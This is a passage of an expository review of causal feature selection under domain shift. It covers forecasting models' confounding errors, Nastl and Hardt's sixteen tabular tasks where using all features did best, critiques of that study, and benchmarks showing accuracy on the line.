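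A model can have a gap of zero and still predict incorrectly. The TimesFM-2.5 score in the table comes from a version with an added regression layer. Without that layer, the model does not use X, so its predictions are the same for both kinds of history and wrong in both cases.

Longer histories did not help. Bai varied their length from 128 to 2,048 time points, and Chronos-2 still had a gap of 0.98 at the longest setting with U hidden. In another test, X had no effect on Y. The models estimated effects of between 0.44 and 0.72 from histories with the common cause, but correctly estimated zero from randomized histories.

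Accurate forecasts did not guarantee correct predictions about the effects of interventions. On DoTime, an outside benchmark of 12,150 simulated cases, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted the level of the outcome more accurately than any other method that lacked privileged information. But they got the direction of the effect right in only 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for a simple regression that did not adjust for confounding.

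The models' internal states contained more information than their forecasts used. Bai trained simple linear classifiers on these states, which correctly identified whether X had been randomized in 96% of cases for Chronos-2 and 94% for TiRex-2. The true effect was also partly recoverable from the states.

Bai also used data from the causal chambers, where the true effects were known because the experimenters had set the controls at random. Here the models underestimated the effects. In the wind tunnel, their response to a change in fan load was 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect, and in the light tunnel, their response to a change in LED current was 0.6 to 0.8 times. These responses hardly varied with the amount of confounding in the history. The exaggerated effects in the simulations may therefore not be typical of real systems, although the models were wrong in both settings.

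Bai trained Chronos-2 further, for a few minutes, on 3,000 simulated series in which an intervention made X random. This reduced the gap by about 80% but raised the average error of the model's ordinary forecasts by 47%. A version of the training that changed fewer parameters and mixed in series like those from the original training reduced the gap by 52% to 61% and raised the forecast error by only 1% to 3%.

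The gentler retraining mostly brought Chronos-2 down to the level of least squares, which is biased when U is hidden. Where X had no effect, the retrained model's estimate was still 0.41, compared with 0.47 before retraining and 0.42 for least squares. On the physical devices, its predicted responses were still too weak in the wind tunnel and were now too strong in the light tunnel.

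## Tests on real tabular data, where using all features did better

In the cases so far, someone had changed a system in a way that was at least partly known. For many models, the change is less clearly defined, as when a model built on data from one region's residents is used in another region. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models that use only causes of the outcome perform better under such changes, and found no task in which they did.

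### Sixteen tasks and three groups of features

The 16 tasks are yes-or-no predictions in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a collection of tabular data sets for studying changes of domain. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features themselves, drawing on published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. They used three labels:

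- Causal: the feature almost certainly affects Y, and an effect of Y on the feature is hard to argue for.
- Arguably causal: all the causal features, plus those that affect Y but that Y may also affect, and those that plausibly affect Y.
- Anti-causal: Y almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue for.

In the diabetes task, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. Some features, such as the survey year, have none of these three labels.

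The table shows seven of the tasks, including all five that have anti-causal features.

| Task | Source domain | Target domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | high school diploma or more | no diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | White | other races | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
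| Hypertension | normal weight or under | overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Poverty | US citizens | non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Hospital mortality | other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |
| ASSISTments (correct answers in an online learning tool) | about 700 schools | 10 schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | none |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to handle changes of domain. They tried 50 settings per method and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out source data. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 for the robustness checks.

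### What they found

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the best accuracy in both the source and target domains, or were within statistical uncertainty of the best. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as models with only the causal ones in every task. In 7 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

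Causal features started with lower accuracy than all features, and in 7 tasks their accuracy also dropped significantly more between source and target. It dropped less only in the hospital mortality task, and that was because the models using causal features predicted the majority outcome for every patient.

The anti-causal features test the argument about effects of Y most directly. Used alone, they predicted no better than a constant in the source domain in any of the five tasks, and they did extremely badly in the target domain in two. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved target accuracy in all five tasks.

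Methods that search for invariance did not help. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant risk minimization (IRM) and four related approaches, and none beat a standard model that used the arguably causal features. IRM looks for a representation of the features from which one classifier is optimal in every source domain. Invariant causal prediction, the test-based method of Peters and colleagues, identified any causes in only one of the six tasks where it could run. That task was predicting unemployment, and one of the supposed causes was whether the person had worked in the previous week, which is an effect of unemployment.

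Sorting the features involves judgement, so Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few mistakes could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random feature subsets in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set only in ASSISTments, and every subset that did so lacked the feature for the skill that a question tests, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly. Its distribution differs greatly between the source and target schools, so a lack of overlap may explain the result, but Nastl and Hardt don't offer an explanation.

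Two things limit what we can infer from the study. The causal sets are very small (4 of 23 features for income and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality), so they omit many real causes. Accuracy also does a poor job of separating good models from bad ones when one outcome is rare. In the unemployment task, the best accuracies in the source domain for the different feature sets are all within about one percentage point of each other. But Nastl and Hardt report the same conclusions for balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal weight.

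### Their experiment on the strength of the shift

Nastl and Hardt also simulated data containing causes of Y, effects of Y, spuriously related features and confounders. They drew the equations at random, trained on 1,000 cases, and tested on 1,000 cases with one kind of variable shifted by 0 to 10. Using all features gave the best target accuracy unless a strong shift acted only on the effects of Y, in which case the causal features did better. The need for a strong shift agrees with the threshold of 1.12 in the running example.

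They think their results are consistent with the theory, because tabular data like theirs are unlikely to meet the conditions of the minimax guarantee for causal features, such as an unchanged equation for Y. They add that social scientists would not expect such data to meet these conditions. Smaller classes, for example, may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but improved them much less in California.

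### Domains as reweightings of one another

One explanation, which Nastl and Hardt propose themselves, is that the target domain contains the same kinds of cases as the source in different proportions. Suppose that going from source to target multiplies the frequency of cases with features x by a positive weight w(x), whatever their outcome. With p(x, y) for the source frequency of features x and outcome y, the target probability of a positive outcome is

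```
P(Y = 1 | x, target) = w(x)·p(x, 1) / (w(x)·p(x, 0) + w(x)·p(x, 1))
                     = P(Y = 1 | x, source)
```

Because the weight cancels, the more likely outcome at each x is the same in both domains, and the classifier that predicts it minimizes the error rate in both. A flexible model with enough source data will come close to this classifier.

The result holds only if the weights depend on the features alone, a condition that Nastl and Hardt leave implicit when they refer to "positive reweightings". In the running example, a shift in Z is also a positive reweighting of the cases, because Gaussian variables can take any value. But those weights depend on Y as well, and the best prediction changes by 0.8δ.

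The cancellation also explains why a smaller feature set can lose more accuracy. Suppose 80% of people in skilled jobs and 20% of other people have a high income in every region, regardless of age. In the source region 60% of people have skilled jobs, and in the target region 40% do. A model given job type is right 80% of the time in both regions. A model given only age predicts a high income for everyone, which is right 56% of the time in the source and 44% in the target. Age and income are related differently in the two regions because the model leaves out occupation, which Nastl and Hardt class as only arguably causal.

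It is unclear whether reweighting describes the 16 tasks. Invariant causal prediction rejected invariance in four of the six tasks where it ran, which is some evidence against exact reweighting. However, the test may have used too simple a model, and with hundreds of thousands of cases it would detect differences too small to affect accuracy.

### Causes with changing relations to the outcome

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the features labelled causal were often less stable than the others. They examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift for individual features in the income, public health insurance and voting tasks, which have the largest gaps between using causal features and using all features. Several features labelled causal show large shifts, including place of birth and race in the income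 task, and age and difficulties with vision or cognition in the insurance task. Many features without a causal label hardly shift. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders.

A third possibility is that another cause of Y shifted. Under the theory, this can change the distribution of Y given one cause, even though the distribution of Y given all its causes stays the same. A plot of single features therefore cannot show that a feature is mislabelled. The measure is also hard to interpret, since its total ranges from 0.01 in one task to about 47 billion in another. The plots do support the weaker claim that many non-causal features were stable enough to be useful.

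Machlanski and colleagues illustrate their point with a simulation in which

```
y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise
```

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of features labelled non-causal, and b contains the fixed weights of the features in r. The training data have s = 1. A linear model with all features predicts better than a model with x alone when the target domain has s = 1, but worse when it has s = −1.

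If r is independent of x and averages zero, and B is the variance of b·r, then with unlimited data the full model's excess error is (1 − s)²B and the causal model's is s²B. The causal model is therefore better whenever s is below one half, even if the relation has not reversed. At s = −1, the full model's excess error is four times the causal model's. However, the simulation is an odd illustration of a causal argument because r appears in the equation that generates y. In a structural model, that makes r a cause of y and the change in s an intervention on the equation for y.

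Some of the real tasks probably involve such interventions too. The hypertension task divides people by body mass index, and Nastl and Hardt report, in summarizing the medical research, that obesity raises the risk of hypertension. The domain indicator therefore has a path into Y that the available features may not block, and the guarantee for causal features does not apply. This could explain why adding effects of Y helped, since they change with Y when the equation for Y changes.

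### Hidden confounders and their stand-ins

Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. For example, state economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When such a variable changes, the relation between the measured causes and Y also changes. Other features may carry information about the hidden variable, so a model that uses them can partly correct for the change.

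The earlier example with a hidden confounder shows how this works. In that example, X = U + N_X and Y = X + U + N_Y, with all variances equal to 1. Add a measured variable Q = U + N_Q, where N_Q has variance 0.25. Q is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. In the source domain, the best prediction of U from X and Q is (X + 4Q)/6, so the best prediction of Y is X + (X + 4Q)/6. If U then shifts by t, both X and Q shift by t and the estimate of U rises by 5t/6, so the prediction of Y is off by only t/6 on average.

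| Predictor | Target risk when U shifts by t | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient, X | 2 + t² | 11 |
| Source regression on X | 1.5 + 0.25t² | 3.75 |
| Source regression on X and Q | 1.167 + 0.028t² | 1.42 |

Reddy and colleagues prove more generally that adding informative stand-ins for a confounder reduces the remaining concept shift, provided that the domains differ only in U. A stand-in can do harm when the domains differ elsewhere. If the intervention instead shifts Q itself by δ, the model with Q has a risk of 1.167 + 0.444δ², which exceeds the 1.5 of the model without it once δ passes 0.87.

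Their evidence that confounders shifted in the real tasks is weaker than their evidence for the mechanism. They estimated four kinds of distribution shift in eight of the data sets, found all four in each, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But other changes, such as a direct intervention on Y combined with a shift in the features, can produce the same pattern. They did not observe any confounders, and asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest what the confounders might be.

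The size of the estimated concept shift is also implausible. Reddy and colleagues measure it by how much information the domain gives about Y once the features are known, and report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight data sets. But a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information, so no true value can exceed 1. The four measures must also satisfy an identity:

```
covariate shift + concept shift = label shift + conditional covariate shift
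```

For the income data, the left side is 0.147 + 2.059 = 2.206 and the right side is 0.075 + 0.168 = 0.243. If the other three estimates are sound, the concept shift is about 0.1 for income and between 0.02 and 0.42 across the eight data sets. There may well be some concept shift, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

Their accuracy figures are more useful because they show how much the choice of features mattered for different methods. The table gives average target accuracy with randomly chosen settings.

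| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimizes the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX (penalizes differences in error between domains) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The conservative causal set did worst with every method. Using all features instead of only the arguably causal ones made little difference for boosted trees and slightly lowered the average for three of the other methods. Nastl and Hardt's finding is therefore strong evidence against using only a few undisputed causes, but much weaker evidence against leaving out features with no plausible effect on the outcome.

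### Benchmarks without a harmful reversal

When researchers compare many models, those with higher source accuracy often have higher target accuracy too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If it always held, selection by source fit would be a good strategy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern comes from benchmarks that contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. According to an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, such a change requires the correlation between the non-causal features and the outcome to reverse in the target domain, or its signal to become weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive link between source and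 target accuracy.

The running example shows both patterns in models that give Z a weight of b and X a weight of 1 − b. As b rises from 0 to 0.8, the source risk falls from 1 to 0.2. If Z shifts by 0.5, the target risk also falls until b reaches 0.67, so models with lower source risk mostly have lower target risk. If Z shifts by 3, the target risk starts to rise at b = 0.1, and lower source risk mostly comes with higher target risk.

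Colored MNIST, an artificial benchmark of handwritten digits, satisfies the condition by design. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that reads every shape correctly is only 75% accurate. According to *Moment Alignment* (2025), colour has a strong positive correlation with the label in two of the three domains and an equally strong negative one in the third. In the usual version, colour matches the label in 90% and 80% of source images but only 10% of target images. The classifier that does best on the source domains follows the colour, averaging 85% accuracy there and 10% in the target. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reports that standard models chosen by their source validation score collapse on this benchmark.

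The wrong labels are essential to this failure. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) varied the number of wrong labels in a version of Colored MNIST and found that source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The running example suggests that this is because a well-fitted model gives unstable features little weight when stable ones almost determine the outcome. If the noise in Y has variance s instead of 1, the weight on Z in the model with both features is s/(s + 0.25), which is 0.8 for s = 1 but only 0.04 for s = 0.01.

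Enough data may then remove most of the harm. In another Colored MNIST experiment, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared ordinary training with training on grey images, where colour cannot mislead the model. The gap in target accuracy fell from 13 percentage points with 500 images to 3 with 2,000. The earlier result that more source data leaves transfer bias unchanged is consistent with this, because it concerns a model that has already converged to its best source predictor.

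Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line, so only a few meet their condition. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) says the audit covered image data sets from the DomainBed and WILDS collections. The researchers also found that spurious correlations were a concern in Civil Comments, a set of two million online comments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* makes a similar distinction, based on different conditions, between data sets with strong, simple spurious signals, such as Colored MNIST, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and Waterbirds (bird photographs), and the subtler shifts typical of DomainBed.

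Stanford HAI's account of the audit mentions no tabular data, so applying the criticism to Nastl and Hardt's tasks is an inference, though a reasonable one, because the feature sets with the best source accuracy in those tasks also had the best target accuracy. But if most natural changes of domain produce accuracy on the line, harmful reversals may be uncommon, and a benchmark without them may represent the changes that most models will face. Discarding such benchmarks would make the remaining ones a better test of robustness to reversals, but would not help a modeller estimate how often to expect one.

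### Failures hidden in the average

A reversal may also affect only some of the target cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for subsets of the target data in which models with higher source accuracy do worse. The method found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the target cases.

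The overall pattern can be positive even when most cases show the opposite. Suppose that a better source model lowers accuracy from 60% to 55% on 55% of the target cases and raises it from 60% to 80% on the rest. Overall accuracy then rises from 60% to about 66%. This average would hide a serious problem if the first group were, for instance, all the patients at one hospital.

This kind of search needs careful interpretation because it selects cases by how the models perform on them. Mislabelled images could form such a subset, since better models would more often disagree with the wrong labels. The argument for an unstable correlation therefore depends on the selected images having something in common. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their subsets are semantically coherent. Even so, the failure of better source models on a subset does not show that a model restricted to causal features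 would succeed there.

Nastl and Hardt report accuracy for each target domain as a whole, so similar groups could go unnoticed in their results. In the diabetes task, for example, the target domain combines every race except White. Nobody has shown that such groups exist in the 16 tasks, but a method like OODSelect could be used to search for them.

### Real data sets where causal selection wins

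Nastl and Hardt argue that advocates of causal methods now bear the burden of proof and should supply real data sets where these methods succeed. The critics have given good reasons why causal features need not do better in the 16 tasks, but their clearest examples where causal features do better use simulated or deliberately altered data. The light-tunnel experiment is an exception, although its researchers knew the causal graph in advance.

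Nastl and Hardt name the pneumonia records and the Boston hospital that changed its records system as promising cases where choosing causes might help. Neither case is clear, because asthma is a cause of death from pneumonia and the hospital's problem was mostly how it recorded the features.

They also point to promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals. Chest X-rays may offer an even better test. According to Stanford HAI, images of collapsed lungs in one medical data set often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The tube is an effect of the condition, and untreated patients don't have one, so a model that relies on it could miss the patients who still need a diagnosis.

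Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new benchmarks. To test causal feature selection, the intervention would also have to leave the equation for Y unchanged, but a pandemic may alter treatments and outcomes as well as the features. Researchers would need to sort the features by causal role before seeing the target results, as Nastl and Hardt did, and to include effects of Y that the intervention does not act on. Otherwise they would again be comparing all features with a few weak causes.
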